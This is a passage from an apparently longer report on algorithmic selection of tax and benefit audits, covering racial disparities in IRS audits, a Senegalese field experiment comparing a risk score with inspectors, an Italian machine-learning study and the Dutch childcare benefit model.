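The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns at random and can check its scores against the results, whereas an insurer that trains a score on its adjusters' suspicions has little to compare it with. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used the random audits to work out whom the IRS would have audited if its scores had predicted something else. The team included IRS and Treasury staff, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published the paper in 2025. The researchers found a large racial disparity that nobody could have seen by looking at a single tax return.

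Tax audits look for honest mistakes as well as fraud, and the scores in this section do not separate the two. A high score means the return probably understates the tax due or claims too much credit.

### Two routes to an audit

The IRS scores individual returns with a formula called the Discriminant Function, or DIF. Henderson and colleagues describe it as a modified form of linear discriminant analysis, which here finds the weighted sum of a return's entries that best separates returns that need a significant correction from those that don't. According to a 2006 edition of the IRS manual, the agency scores different items for different classes of return and adds up the scores. The items and their weights are confidential. Elzayn and colleagues learned how the IRS selects returns, but could not publish anything that would help taxpayers avoid an audit.

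Under the 2006 manual, the highest-scoring returns went to classifiers, employees who screened them by hand. A classifier decides whether the IRS should audit a return and which issues the auditor should examine, according to *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by Congress's audit agency, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). This happens before the IRS contacts the taxpayer. Under the IRS manual, managers also review the classifiers' decisions.

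The IRS has since automated much of this step. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), an independent watchdog, describes the change in *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025). In the division for small businesses and self-employed people, a machine-learning model replaced the manual classification of individual returns. The model learns how the entries on a return normally relate to one another and uses those relationships to detect suspect returns. The IRS moved 14 human classifiers to auditing, and its managers estimated that the extra audits could produce about $26.1 million a year in additional tax. A second model, for choosing which returns to audit, was still in a pilot.

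The other route, the Dependent Database, selects returns without a classifier. It covers refundable credits, which the government pays out even when they exceed the tax a person owes. The most important is the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which supports low- and middle-income workers and pays more to those with children. A taxpayer can claim a child only if they are related and live together for more than half the year.

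As GAO describes the process, a set of rules first compares each return with outside records, such as custody orders and a register linking children to their birth parents. A second model gives the flagged returns a risk score. The IRS then audits them automatically from the highest score down until it has filled its planned workload. In fiscal year 2022 the division that handles these credits carried out 326,850 audits. The Dependent Database supplied 264,577 of them (81 per cent) and manual classification 4,260 (1.3 per cent).

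People in this process make decisions about batches of returns, and nobody has to decide whether a particular family should be audited. Staff plan how many audits of each type to carry out every month. They can prioritise recovering money, keeping the share of fruitless audits low, keeping audits short or getting a high response rate, and in recent years they have prioritised recovering money. Managers and programmers also meet once a year to discuss the rules. An employee may first weigh the evidence about a family after the IRS has sent a letter asking for documents, and by then it has usually frozen the credit.

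GAO found faults in the score itself. The second model had 44 rules that predicted a correction, each with a confidence value, and it combined the total of these values with the number of rules a return had triggered. A return could therefore trigger all the rules that another return did, plus others, and still get a lower score. The same can happen with a simple average. Two rules with values of 0.9 and 0.8 average 0.85, but adding a third with a value of 0.5 lowers the average to 0.73. A reviewer who opened one file might notice an out-of-date custody order, but would have no reason to suspect a fault in how the score was calculated.

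Some of the risk scores also differed by the taxpayer's sex, and the IRS had not updated them since 2001. The IRS replaced the second model with a newer machine-learning model in 2024. The IRS manual section *Campus Exam Return Selection, Delivery and Monitoring* (2025) still included a separate approval procedure for the Dependent Database.

### When no reply counts as a hit

The IRS judges the Dependent Database mainly by its no-change rate, the share of audits that leave the return as the taxpayer filed it. A low rate is supposed to mean that the IRS is auditing the right people, but the IRS also withholds the refund and records a change when a taxpayer does not answer its letters. Officials told GAO that between 25 and 36 per cent of Dependent Database audits ended without a reply in fiscal years 2017 to 2022.

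The no-change rate can mislead when many taxpayers do not reply. Suppose one score leads to 100 audits. In 55 the taxpayer replies and the auditor finds an error, in 15 the taxpayer replies and the return is correct, and in 30 nobody replies. The no-change rate is 15 per cent. A second score also leads to 100 audits, with 28 errors, 12 correct returns and 60 audits without a reply. Its no-change rate is lower, at 12 per cent, even though the share of correct returns among taxpayers who replied has risen from 21 to 30 per cent.

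In the pilot, the 2024 model had a lower no-change rate than its predecessor, but it also selected many returns whose audits ended by default because the taxpayer did not reply or sent an insufficient reply. IRS research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply than others.

In response to part of this criticism, IRS officials said that earlier research did not suggest that many of the people who failed to reply were entitled to the credit. They estimated that the resulting overstatement of errors was similar for Black taxpayers and others, but acknowledged that people who do not reply are hard to study. GAO recommended that the IRS calculate the no-change rate with and without these cases. This would take little work and would at least show how much of an apparent improvement came from unanswered letters.

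### Measuring a disparity that the agency does not record

The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, so Elzayn and colleagues had to estimate it. They used about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and roughly 780,000 ordinary audits of those returns. For each return they estimated the probability that the main filer was Black from the person's first name, surname and neighbourhood. The method amounts to

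odds of being Black = population odds × first-name ratio × surname ratio × neighbourhood ratio

where each ratio compares how common that name or neighbourhood is among Black people and among everyone else. Suppose the population odds are 12 to 88, a first name is three times as common among Black people, and the surname and the neighbourhood are each twice as common. The odds become 144 to 88, or a probability of 62 per cent.

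The formula assumes that names and neighbourhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false. The researchers therefore checked their estimates against the race that about 2.5 million taxpayers had reported in North Carolina voter records. The estimated probabilities matched the true shares fairly well.

They then used two methods to estimate audit rates from the probabilities, and these methods err in opposite directions. Suppose half of taxpayers have a 20 per cent probability of being Black, and the IRS audits 0.7 per cent of them. The other half have an 80 per cent probability, and the IRS audits 1.3 per cent of them.

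The first method counts each taxpayer partly as Black and partly as non-Black, in proportion to their estimated probability of being Black. This gives audit rates of 1.18 per cent for Black taxpayers and 0.82 per cent for non-Black taxpayers, a gap of 0.36 percentage points. It misses any difference between Black and non-Black taxpayers who have the same estimated probability. The second method draws a straight line through the two groups and extends it to probabilities of 0 and 100 per cent, where the audit rates are 0.5 and 1.5 per cent, a gap of 1 percentage point. This attributes the whole slope to race, including any part that comes from something else, such as poverty in certain neighbourhoods.

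The true gap lies between the two results if two conditions hold. The first is that, among people with the same estimated probability, the IRS audits Black taxpayers more often. The second is that, among people of the same race, audits become more common as the estimated probability rises. Both conditions held in the North Carolina data, for all taxpayers and for people claiming the EITC.

Across the whole country, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. The gap was between 0.81 and 1.34 percentage points, when the overall audit rate was about half a per cent. Other methods of estimating race gave similar results, as did other tax years between 2010 and 2018.

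In the researchers' main breakdown, 70 to 73 per cent of the gap in audit rates came from differences among EITC claimants, with the IRS auditing Black claimants 2.9 to 4.4 times as often as others. The exact share depends on the method, but this component was important in every version. Only about a fifth of the gap arose because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits EITC claimants more often. The gap was widest among unmarried men who claimed dependants.

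Nearly all of the disparity came from audits by post. By the lower estimate, they accounted for 0.80 of the 0.81 points, and in-person audits for 0.01. Among EITC claimants, the Dependent Database accounted for 78.5 per cent of the gap.

### What the audits were looking for

The selection was automated and did not use race, so the researchers ruled out that the IRS was treating identical EITC returns differently by race. They also found that, at every level of underpayment, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than other claimants, so differences in unpaid tax could not fully explain the disparity.

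To find out what a different score would have done, Elzayn and colleagues needed to know what audits would have found in returns the IRS had not selected. Ordinary audits cover only selected returns, which creates the selective labels problem, so the researchers used random audits from the IRS's National Research Program. The IRS randomly draws these returns from groups defined by income and credits claimed and examines each one almost line by line, and weights make the sample represent all taxpayers. They pooled 71,878 such audits from 2010 to 2014, treated the returns claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC) as the whole population, and simulated choosing which ones to audit.

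They tried choosing audits to find the most unpaid tax from any source, and choosing them to find the largest overclaims of refundable credits, as the Dependent Database is meant to do. For each objective, they simulated a perfect selection, which used the true amounts found by the auditors, and a realistic one, which used a random forest's predictions. All the rates below use the lower of the two estimates of disparity and hold the share of EITC returns audited at 1.45 per cent.

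| How EITC returns were selected | Audit rate, Black claimants | Audit rate, other claimants | Average underpayment found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actual audits, 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | not simulated |
| Largest credit overclaims, predicted | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| Largest credit overclaims, known | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Most unpaid tax, predicted | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| Most unpaid tax, known | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

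Changing the objective reversed the disparity. It also raised the average amount found with the realistic model by about 70 per cent.

This is because each objective finds different kinds of error. An overclaimed credit can be no larger than the maximum credit, which for the EITC was $6,143 in 2014, but unreported business income has no such limit. The people with the most unpaid tax were mostly business owners who had hidden so much income that they appeared to qualify for the EITC, and they were disproportionately non-Black. Large credit overclaims usually involved a child the taxpayer was not entitled to claim. Auditors found such errors on about 27 per cent of Black claimants' returns and 16 per cent of others'. Elzayn and colleagues suggest that family structure is one cause, since a person who helps support an unmarried partner's child often cannot claim that child.

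The simulations did not use the IRS's actual models, which are confidential, so the evidence that the objective matters in practice is indirect. The simulated credit model used largely the same information as the IRS and produced almost the same disparity. The returns the IRS actually audited were also much more like those this model ranked highly than those with high predicted unpaid tax.

The objective explains only part of the gap. A perfect search for credit overclaims would have produced a gap of 1.08 points, but the actual gap was 1.96. Some of the remainder probably comes from prediction errors that affect racial groups unevenly. For example, birth records for children claimed by Black taxpayers were much more likely to lack the father's name, so a father who correctly claimed his child could appear unrelated to the child.

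Cost may help explain why the IRS has stayed with audits of credits. An EITC audit cost the agency about $370 if the return had substantial business income and $23 otherwise. Predicting total unpaid tax instead would raise the share of these business returns from 3 to 93 per cent of EITC audits. On those figures, the average cost of an audit would rise from roughly $33 to $345. With the realistic model, each audit would bring in about $4,200 more for the extra $312, before appeals and uncollected debts. The added revenue would easily cover the added cost, but an agency with a fixed number of trained auditors would have to do fewer EITC audits, at least at first.

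### Whether tax is missing, or how much

The choice of what to predict also affects which income groups the IRS audits. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) used the same random audits to compare a classification model, which predicts whether a return understates the tax by more than $200, with a regression model, which predicts the amount of the understatement.

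One hypothetical return has a 90 per cent chance of being $500 short, and another has a 30 per cent chance of being $20,000 short. Classification ranks the first return higher. Regression compares the expected amounts, $450 and $6,000, and ranks the second higher. If the IRS then divides those amounts by the cost of each audit, using the $23 and $370 above, the first return yields about $20 for every dollar spent and the second about $16, so the first ranks higher again.

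Black and colleagues found that, on the tax data, more flexible classification models were more accurate than simple ones but moved audits from high-income to middle-income taxpayers. Regression moved audits towards high-income taxpayers and brought in more revenue. Ranking returns by revenue per dollar of audit cost put nearly all the audits on lower-income taxpayers, even when the predictions came from regression.

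The choice of what to predict matters because the DIF score has historically been a classification model. It also matters because, in the random audits, both the share of returns with an error and the average amount tended to be higher in higher income groups. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners more often than any other income group except people earning close to $1 million.

The researchers also tried standard techniques for making a model's errors more equal across groups. These reduced some of the differences between income groups but cost a great deal of revenue. Changing what the model predicted worked better and required no adjustment for fairness.

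Random audits made these comparisons possible. Henderson and colleagues proposed combining them with targeted audits. The IRS would audit some of the highest-scoring returns and group the rest by predicted underpayment. It would then repeatedly select a group, with riskier groups more likely to be selected, and audit a random return from it.

The IRS would know each return's chance of selection, so it could use the audit results to estimate underpayment among taxpayers it did not audit. An audited return that had a 1 in 10 chance of selection would count as ten returns, and one that had a 1 in 1,000 chance would count as a thousand. A similar method, described in the first section, recovered almost as much money as always choosing the returns with the highest scores. But a few unusual returns with large weights can distort the estimate, so the IRS would have to set a minimum chance of selection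 for the safest groups.

### What a reviewer could have caught

The simulations suggest that having a person check each selected return would not have removed the racial disparity. When the selection used the known credit overclaims, every selected return contained an error. Even a flawless reviewer who dropped every correct return would therefore have dropped none, and the audit rate would still have been 2.31 per cent for Black claimants and 1.23 per cent for others.

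About 11 per cent of the returns selected by predicted overclaims had no underpayment. Suppose a reviewer dropped all of these returns and, implausibly, they all belonged to Black taxpayers. The rates in the table imply that about a fifth of EITC claimants were Black, so the audit rate for Black claimants would fall from 2.84 to roughly 2.1 per cent, still nearly twice the rate for other claimants. Most of the disparity would remain even if the reviewer judged every file correctly, because it depends on which returns the IRS did not select.

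Individual review could still help with the part that comes from prediction errors. A caseworker who knows that birth records often lack a father's name can ignore that flag, or ask for other evidence before the IRS freezes a refund. A caseworker with hundreds of files might also notice that nearly all of them concern children and hardly any concern business income. But the caseworker would not see the unselected returns, and the files do not record race.

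The choice of what to predict is a more likely explanation than human screening for the near absence of a disparity in in-person audits. Human classifiers have traditionally screened returns with high DIF scores, but these audits also come from programmes that rank returns by total underpayment, a different objective from the Dependent Database's. In the simulations, a model that ranked returns by total underpayment reversed the disparity among EITC claimants without any reviewer. Finding this out took name and census data, random audits and a comparison across the whole ranking, none of which is part of a classifier's job.

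### The response since 2023

The researchers first released their findings in January 2023. By June, the IRS's own analysts had confirmed the disparity. They said that outdated models and incomplete data on children's homes and relationships might have caused it. The IRS announced that it would audit more wealthy people, partnerships and large companies. In May 2024 it said it had taken steps to address the disparity and was "overhauling compliance efforts", as Fortune (2024) reported.

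The inspector general (TIGTA) reviewed these efforts a year later in *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025). The IRS had developed and tested two new models for selecting EITC returns, and had moved staff from EITC audits to other work. According to TIGTA, the IRS did not yet have results and still needed to define its process for reducing the disparity. Fewer EITC audits should narrow the gap in the population as a whole, because so much of the gap came from those audits. The gap among EITC claimants may remain, since the IRS could still rank their returns using the same objective. Audits of high-income people increased in fiscal year 2024, but TIGTA's *High-Income Individual Examinations Increased in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) reported that the IRS had not settled key terms and methods for complying with a 2022 Treasury directive.

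A more basic problem was that the IRS could not show whether its new selection models worked. TIGTA's May 2025 review found that the IRS had no process for comparing the models with the methods they had replaced. One of the models had taken over from human classifiers, and the IRS could say how many employees this had freed but not whether the model chose better than they had.

The inspector general recommended using past audit results to monitor and improve the models, and the IRS agreed, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance. This is sensible for monitoring the models but riskier for training them. If the IRS trains a model to treat unanswered letters as confirmed errors, the model will learn to find people who do not reply. Results from random audits would be safer training data, but that programme has problems too. FedScoop's *IRS dinged by GAO for subpar documentation of AI audit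 models* reported that in 2024 GAO criticised a pilot that used AI to choose the sample for research audits, because the IRS had not finished documenting its models.

The IRS had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from the 10 it reported in 2022, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Of these, 43 concerned tax compliance and fraud, and 18 of the 43 were in operation. Most of the compliance and fraud systems produce a risk score or recommendation, which an official reviews before deciding whether to start an audit or investigation. GAO found only two fraud systems that automated a decision without human review. One pauses a refund when it detects possible identity theft, and an employee looks at the case afterwards.

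This description is hard to reconcile with GAO's own 2024 report, which describes selection from the Dependent Database's ranked list as automatic. The conflict may arise partly because "an official reviews the output" can describe either a person who reads a return or a manager who approves a list. The inventory was also unreliable. More than a quarter of its entries did not explain how the system would benefit the agency, and it omitted some tools for building criminal cases.

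The IRS now has fewer people who could do the reviewing. Its research group told GAO that it had lost 63 employees who worked on AI at least part of the time, and Money (2026) reported that the agency had lost nearly a third of its audit staff. GAO also found that, by December 2025, the IRS had carried out only two of 16 recommendations from three earlier reports, including the one on refundable credits.

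GAO's *Tax Fraud* (September 2026) estimated that tax fraud costs the federal government between $116 billion and $304 billion a year, or roughly 2 to 6 per cent of all tax owed. The IRS regularly assessed its fraud risks and screened refunds, but it had no antifraud strategy and no part of the agency in charge of coordinating the work. Without either, each division can improve its score against its own target, as happened with the Dependent Database and credits, while larger losses elsewhere get less attention.

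## Senegal: a field experiment with a score inspectors could understand

The Internal Revenue Service replaced human classifiers with a model and could not show that the model chose better returns. Senegal's tax administration tested a similar change in a field experiment. From 2018, it used a ranking by risk score to choose about half of its planned audits of firms, while inspectors chose the other half as before. The score was simple enough to calculate by hand, and its designers explained it to inspectors in a workshop and a written note.

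*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports in its revised results that audits selected by the score were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than audits chosen by inspectors, and detected 47 per cent less evasion.

In this system the inspector is the reviewer, who decides whether to open a referred case and then assesses any unpaid tax. The evasion figures come from those assessments, so a case that an inspector neglects can look the same in the records as a case with no unpaid tax.

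### Seven steps to a score

Before the experiment, inspectors had no formula for choosing firms. They followed rules of thumb, such as avoiding small firms and recently audited ones, according to *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022), an early draft based on partial data. The researchers and the tax administration built the score in seven steps.

1. They merged each firm's returns for value added tax (VAT), corporate income tax and payroll tax, then added third-party data. These came from customs, from records of government payments to suppliers, and from firms' reports of their dealings with one another.
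2. They chose discrepancy indicators, which compare a firm's declarations with other records about the same firm. One example is declared sales that look too low given the firm's imports.
3. They chose anomaly indicators, which compare a firm with similar firms. An unusually low profit margin is one.
4. They defined the peer groups for these comparisons, putting together firms of similar size in the same sector.
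5. They gave each indicator a value. A discrepancy gets 1 to 10 points, depending on which tenth of the distribution it falls into. An anomaly gets one point if the firm is in the most extreme tenth of its peers.
6. They set the weights by judgement. Discrepancies count for more, because a low margin may only reflect a bad year or poor management.
7. They added up the weighted values for each year and then summed four years, with slightly more weight on recent ones.

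The last version of the score had four discrepancy indicators and six anomaly indicators.

For example, an invented importer of building materials declares sales of 200 million CFA francs in the latest year, but customs records show imports worth 260 million. This gap is in the ninth decile of the distribution, so it gets 9 points. Business customers also report buying more from the firm than it declared selling, a smaller gap that gets 4 points. The firm's profit margin is in the lowest tenth of its peer group, an anomaly that gets 1 point. With invented weights of 2 for discrepancies and 1 for anomalies, the year's total is 2 × (9 + 4) + 1 = 27.

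| Year | Customs gap | Customers' gap | Low margin | Year's total | Weight of year | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 11 | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 14 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 21 | 1.1 | 23.1 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 1 | 27 | 1.2 | 32.4 |
| Total | | | | | | 80.5 |

An inspector can use a calculator to work out how much each component adds to this score. The customs gap contributes 53.0 points, the customers' gap 24.2 and the low margin 3.3, so the import records are the place to start.

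The same calculation shows two weaknesses in the score. If the firm sold imported goods without declaring the sales, both gaps could reflect the same missing income, and the score would count it twice. The score also depends heavily on what the administration knows about a firm. Without third-party records, the importer would score 3.3 for the same conduct, and even a firm that triggered all six anomaly indicators every year would reach only 25.8 with these weights. In Senegal, third-party data existed for only about 28 per cent of taxpayers.

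The designers preferred this method to machine learning because they wanted inspectors to understand why a firm looked risky, and because they had few digitised results from past audits on which to train a model. A random forest they tried early in the project predicted past evasion about as accurately as the simple indicators but was harder to adjust and interpret.

### Two lists of firms

*Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, the trial's registration (Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr, 2018), describes how the researchers assembled the first year's programme. Inspectors proposed firms without knowing the scores. The researchers then ranked the firms in each tax office by score and took about the same number from the top.

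The programme included two kinds of audit. In a full audit, a team visits the firm and may keep requesting information for up to a year. In a desk audit, one inspector examines the records from the office, often without the firm knowing. In the first year, the researchers chose 202 of the 798 desk audits at random.

Inspectors chose very different firms from those selected by the score. Only 16 of the 317 full audits and 33 of the 798 desk audits were of firms on both lists. By the score's measure, the inspectors' choices for desk audits were only slightly riskier than firms picked at random. Their average risk scores were 33 and 25 respectively, compared with 95 for score-selected firms, according to slides from Economic Development and Institutions, the research programme that funded the work (EDI, 2018).

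Inspectors mainly looked for larger firms. Bachas and colleagues found that the firms inspectors chose declared 50 to 80 per cent more revenue than those selected by the score. Firms that declared less than 16 million CFA francs a year (about €25,000) had almost no chance of appearing on an inspector's list, but firms with extremely low declarations had nearly a 10 per cent chance of being selected by the score. Some of those firms may have been hiding most of their sales, but others were probably just small, and even a successful audit of a small firm brings in little money.

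Inspectors knew which cases they had not chosen, because their spreadsheets marked both score-selected and random cases as "New methods". The researchers suggested an order of work that mixed the different kinds of case, and the director-general signed a guideline telling staff to follow it. But nobody could enforce this order, and inspectors' pay and career prospects did not depend on following it.

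### What the audits found

The 2022 draft gives the most detailed account of what inspectors did, although its data were incomplete. The table shows its averages for the 2019 programme in seven tax offices around Dakar. The column for random cases covers only desk audits, while the others include both desk and full audits.

| | Inspectors' choices | Score-selected | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
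| Audits started | 63% | 49% | 58% |
| Hit rate among started audits | 57% | 31% | 31% |
| Average days spent on a case | 41 | 19 | 5 |

A hit here is an audit that ended in an adjustment to the firm's tax. The score did no better than chance, but the comparison is rough because the columns contain different kinds of audit. The draft's regressions for desk audits in 2018 to 2020 adjust for tax office, sector and year. In these regressions, score-selected cases were 8 percentage points less likely than inspectors' choices to end in an adjustment, and random cases were 15 points less likely. The score therefore seems to have been better than random selection at finding cases that would end in an adjustment, but worse than the inspectors.

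Later versions changed the results considerably. Brockmeyer reported in a seminar abstract that both methods detected similar amounts of evasion and that score-selected audits took less time and staff. The first 2025 version by Bachas and colleagues then reported that score-selected audits were 18 percentage points less likely to take place and detected 89 per cent less evasion. Their discussion paper, issued through the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of economists, gives the same figures.

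The revision from 89 to 47 per cent is large. For every 100 francs of evasion detected by the audits inspectors chose, audits chosen by the score would have detected 11 francs on the old figure and 53 on the new one. The revised abstract does not explain the change. The revised figures also appear in the World Bank's record of the study's code and data, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026). Two World Bank reviewers reran the code and reproduced every table and figure in the main part of the paper (Reyes Retana and Smith, 2026, *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*). They reviewed the package's third submission, so the figures may have been corrected during checking, but they do not mention a correction. The revised figures are the ones to use, with some caution about their exact size.

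The meaning of the 47 per cent also depends on whether it counts audits that never took place as detecting nothing. Suppose it does, and inspectors carried out 57 per cent of the audits they chose themselves and 40 per cent of those the score selected. The lower completion rate alone would then reduce detected evasion by 30 per cent, and each completed score-selected audit would have detected about a quarter less than a completed audit chosen by an inspector. If the figure covers only completed audits, the difference per audit is the full 47 per cent.

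### Three flags and a spreadsheet

The researchers also tested whether extra information about a case would help inspectors. They randomly varied how much information came with each desk audit, including the audits inspectors had chosen themselves. According to the registration by Bachas and colleagues, inspectors received nothing extra for some cases and the firm's three main risk flags for others. For a third group, they received the flags and a spreadsheet with four years of the firm's tax declarations and third-party records. The 2022 draft describes the treatments slightly differently, with readable data for one sample of cases and flags for another.

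For the invented importer, the flags would have been the customs gap, the customers' gap and the low margin. The spreadsheet would also have let the inspector check the figures behind those flags without searching several databases.

Bachas and colleagues found that the extra information made inspectors 3.5 percentage points more likely to start an audit but had no detectable effect on the results. Audits with the information were 0.4 percentage points more likely to end in an adjustment, and inspectors assessed about the same amounts.

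These estimates are too imprecise to show that the information was useless. The standard error for adjustments was 3.35 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a 6-point fall to a 7-point rise. For the size of the first assessment, the range is from about 28 per cent lower to 25 per cent higher. The regressions also combine the different kinds of information, so they cannot show whether flags alone had less effect than flags with data.

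Another reason to expect a weak effect is that every firm has three highest indicators, even if its records are nearly clean. Many of the flags went to inspectors whose cases had low scores, and those flags may have pointed to trivial differences. A more informative test would compare high-scoring cases with and without flags.

According to the registration, inspectors received the three main flags for every full audit selected by the score. Yet in the 2022 draft, they were about 12 percentage points less likely to start these audits than full audits they had chosen themselves, a larger gap than for desk audits. The flags did not remove inspectors' reluctance, and without a comparison group it is impossible to tell whether they reduced it.

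The abstracts of the later versions do not mention the information treatment, so its results still rest on the incomplete 2022 data. The inspectors' behaviour suggests that giving someone reasons can persuade them to open a file without helping them find more in it. Experiments with payment-fraud analysts, described in a later section, test more directly how feature attributions affect decisions.

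### Expertise, data or reluctance

Bachas and colleagues attribute the revised results to inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. An inspector may know that a firm has opened a new warehouse, or that its owner runs another business under a relative's name, neither of which appears on a tax return. In the revised paper, they also found that a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately, which suggests that the simple formula was not the main problem. The algorithm was a random forest, according to the guide to the study's code (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025), in *README*). Such an algorithm can learn only from audits that took place, so it may miss kinds of evasion that inspectors rarely look for.

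The draft contains some evidence that the results depended heavily on third-party data. For firms without such data, inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to start a score-selected full audit than one they had chosen. For firms with it, the difference was only about 1 point. Among the full audits that inspectors started, score-selected cases without third-party data were 11 points less likely than inspectors' choices to end in an adjustment, while those with it were about 10 points more likely. This is one of several subgroup comparisons in a preliminary draft, so it needs confirmation. If it holds, the score worked where the administration had outside records to compare with a firm's declarations, and inspectors' knowledge was most valuable where it had no such records.

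Reluctance probably contributed too. Inspectors started fewer score-selected audits at almost every firm size, and Brockmeyer reported that the firms' observable characteristics could not explain the gap. Inspectors could not distinguish score-selected cases from random ones. Counts of desk audits from 2018 imply that they started 43 per cent of the score-selected audits and 39 per cent of the random ones, compared with 68 per cent of those they had chosen themselves.

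The shared label may even have damaged the score's reputation. An inspector who found nothing in several "New methods" cases could not know that some had been chosen at random, and could reasonably conclude that the score was poor. This cannot explain the reluctance over full audits, because none of those were chosen at random.

Inspectors also had plenty of work outside the annual programme. The administration had used the score to select half of the planned cases, but in the draft's records for 2018 to 2020, 73 per cent of the desk audits and 47 per cent of the full audits that inspectors started were not in the programme.

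Score-selected cases took an average of 19 days instead of 41, and the reason is unclear. The firms may have been smaller, the enquiries better targeted, or the inspectors may have made less effort. Brockmeyer's abstract presents the shorter audits as an advantage. But if inspectors gave up sooner on cases they distrusted, they would also have found less, which would have seemed to confirm their doubts.

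The way the researchers assigned desk audits may have added to the difference. They gave score-selected and random cases to inspectors at random within each tax office, while inspectors kept the firms they had proposed. Inspectors tend to specialise by sector or area, so a score-selected case could easily go to someone who did not know the business. In a field experiment at a Peruvian environmental enforcement agency, Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) found that timely completion fell by 5 percentage points when an algorithm assigned cases to analysts instead of managers doing so as usual, because managers had been matching complex cases to experienced analysts.

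Inspectors' incentives are harder to assess. The researchers could not legally change inspectors' pay. Their registration lists an "inspector bonus" among the financial results of an audit, so inspectors may have had a personal reason to favour large firms with more tax to recover. Bribery could also have influenced which firms they chose. The revised paper found that score-selected audits did not reduce corruption, but this is only weak evidence that inspectors chose firms honestly, since the same inspectors handled both kinds of audit and could have asked any firm for a bribe.

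Separating expertise from reluctance would require a different experiment. The administration could have inspectors exchange lists, so that each received a mixture of score-selected firms and colleagues' choices without knowing which was which. Removing the "New methods" label alone would not be enough, because inspectors would recognise the firms they had proposed. If the colleagues' choices still produced more, the likely reason would be inspectors' judgement in choosing firms. If the difference disappeared, the reason would be effort or an inspector's knowledge of particular firms.

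### Replacing only the weakest audits in Italy

*Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, an Italian study by Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, reached a much more favourable result for algorithmic selection. The researchers used tax returns and audit records for Italy's sole proprietors, people who run a business in their own name, to train a model to predict which audits would detect evasion. They estimated that replacing the least promising 10 per cent of audits with the same number chosen by the algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38 per cent.

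Suppose 100 audits detect €100,000 in total, and the ten least promising detect nothing. To raise the total by 38 per cent, their replacements would have to detect an average of €3,800 each, compared with €1,000 across the original 100. The gain therefore depends on the model selecting some very good cases that officials had passed over, as well as removing poor ones.

The results from Senegal and Italy are compatible because an algorithm could be less accurate than officials on average and still improve on their weakest choices. In Senegal, the score filled half the programme, and its selections were compared with inspectors' best choices as well as their worst. The Italian study compared the algorithm's selections only with the audits that looked least worthwhile.

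The Italian researchers also had far more data, including enough past audits to train a model. Officials had chosen whom to audit, so the selective labels problem arises again. Battaglini and colleagues designed their method to deal with this without random audits, but its estimates for unaudited people still depend on assumptions that a field experiment would test directly.

The Italian estimate also comes from historical records, so no inspector had to accept and work on an unfamiliar case. If inspectors had skipped 30 per cent of the replacement audits in the example above, the gain would have fallen from 38 to about 27 per cent. Less effort on the remaining cases would have reduced it further. A later section covers experiments on the opposite problem, where reviewers defer too readily to a score.

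To try the Italian approach and replace only the weakest tenth of its inspectors' proposals, Senegal's tax administration would have needed a reliable way to identify those proposals in advance. In 2018 it had few digitised audit results from which to develop one.

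## Dutch benefit fraud models: scores without reasons, and an interpretable replacement

Senegal's inspectors could work out a firm's score with a calculator, but still did not inspect many of the selected firms. Officials at the Dutch tax authority, by contrast, had to check high-scoring applications for childcare benefit without knowing why they had scored highly. Their model became part of a scandal that brought down the Dutch government in 2021. Rotterdam used a much larger model to rank its welfare recipients until 2021. Amsterdam tried to avoid these failures with Smart Check, an interpretable model that showed staff the reasons for each referral, but ended the pilot in 2023 after disappointing results.

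All three models predicted whether an application or a benefit was incorrect, so they treated honest mistakes and fraud alike.

### The childcare benefit model

Childcare benefit covers part of what working or studying parents spend on registered childcare, from a third of the cost for high earners to 96 per cent for the lowest earners. About 583,000 households received it in 2020. The tax authority's benefits department pays it in advance, often before anyone can check the application, and calculates the final amount after the year ends. An error on the form can therefore leave a parent with a large debt.

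In 2013 the department introduced a risk classification model to catch such errors before it paid. Most public knowledge of the model comes from the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, whose investigators visited the department twice and obtained eight versions of the model's scorecard. The authority published its findings in July 2020 in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*.

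Staff trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Training produced a scorecard with points for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare centre. The points determined a risk score between 0 and 1, and an application needed points on several indicators to score highly.

According to one employee, the model scored all the applications in a month and officials manually checked the 100 with the highest scores. The department said that officials in principle checked every application that scored above 0.8, then the highest-scoring ones below that. The two descriptions are consistent only if no more than 100 applications a month scored above 0.8.

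One indicator was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. People with Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. In the May 2018 scorecard, the indicator's two values were worth 8 and −1 points, though the effect on a family's ranking would depend on the points for other indicators. The department's director said that not being Dutch increased the assessed risk but could not produce a high score by itself. Documents confirm that the model used the indicator from March 2016 to October 2018, and the tax authority said the model had used it since 2013. The authority dropped it when retraining showed that nationality no longer helped to predict errors.

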